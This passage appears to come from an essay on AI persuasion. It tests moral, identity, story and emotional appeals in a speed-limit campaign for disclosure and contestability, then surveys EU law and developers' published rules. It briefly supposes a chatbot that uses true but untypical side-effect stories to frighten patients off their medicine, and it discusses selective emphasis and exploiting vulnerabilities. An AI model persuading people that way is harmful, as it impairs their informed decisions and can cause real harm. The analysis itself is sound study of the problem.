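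In the disclosure test, the persuader adds a sentence about its methods to each message. In the moral message it could write, "I chose this argument because you said people should answer for their own actions." The listener may dislike having the argument tailored to them, but the disclosure doesn't change whatever duties drivers have when they pass someone's door. In the identity message it would have to write, "I have never lived here, and I don't know how the locals drive," which would leave little of the appeal. Admitting that Maya is invented removes any value the near miss had as evidence, though the story can still illustrate what a lower limit is for.

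An appeal can pass this test without keeping its full effect. Even a factual chatbot lost about half of its influence when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed its aim and instructions. People who saw the disclosure also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, even when the campaign was honest. A better standard is whether a listener who knows how and why the persuader made the appeal would still count it as a reason.

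People can contest an appeal only if it gives them something to argue with. A driver can answer the moral message by saying that roads exist for getting places and that pedestrians have duties as well. To disagree with the identity message, the driver has to either give up a claim to be a proper local or argue about who counts as one, and neither has much to do with the speed limit. The obvious question about the brakes message is how likely a crash is on this street, and a persuader that can answer it truthfully is using evidence again.

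Of the four non-evidential messages, moral reframing does best on these tests and the identity appeal does worst. The story and the emotional message can do well or badly, depending on whether the persuader will say how common the event is.

### What the law and developers' rules say

The European Union's AI Act restricts manipulation even when every statement is true. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

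- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- It causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the ban requires both process harm and outcome harm. None of the 20 mph messages comes close to meeting it, since signing a petition does nobody significant harm. A chatbot that used true but untypical stories about side effects to frighten patients off their medicine might meet all four conditions. A separate ban in the same article covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely.

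The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on prohibited AI practices (2025) leave lawful persuasion outside the ban. They allow a system to appeal to emotion as well as reason if it is open about its aims and gives people accurate information to decide for themselves. This is close to the disclosure test, but it would apply only when the ban's other conditions, including significant harm, were in question.

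Neither the EU's chatbot rules nor its political advertising rules fully cover political persuasion by chatbots. Article 50 of the AI Act requires a notice for chatbots, but the notice need not state what the chatbot is trying to make people think. Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. Advertisers who use personal data for targeting must also explain the main logic behind it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that this regulation does not govern chatbots, and suggest it would be a better model for them than a label that says only "AI-generated".

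Some developers' published rules go further than the law because they apply without proof of harm. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026) allows appeals to emotion or self-interest only when they are accurate and relevant. It tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses, and it counts true statements as deceptive when they are used deliberately to create a false impression. It also suggests that if Claude would be uncomfortable revealing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Under these rules, the message about brakes would be acceptable on a dangerous street, but using Sam's story to exaggerate the risk would not.

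The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts or selective emphasis. It is less clear about agendas supplied by customers, which AI persuaders usually serve. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies partly fill this gap by barring customers from using its services to manipulate people or for political campaigning.

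In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model's abilities call for extra precautions. The threshold covers models that could cause severe, large-scale harm by changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It does not classify individual messages as acceptable or unacceptable. By contrast, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its own safety framework in April 2025, leaving it to its Model Spec and usage policies.
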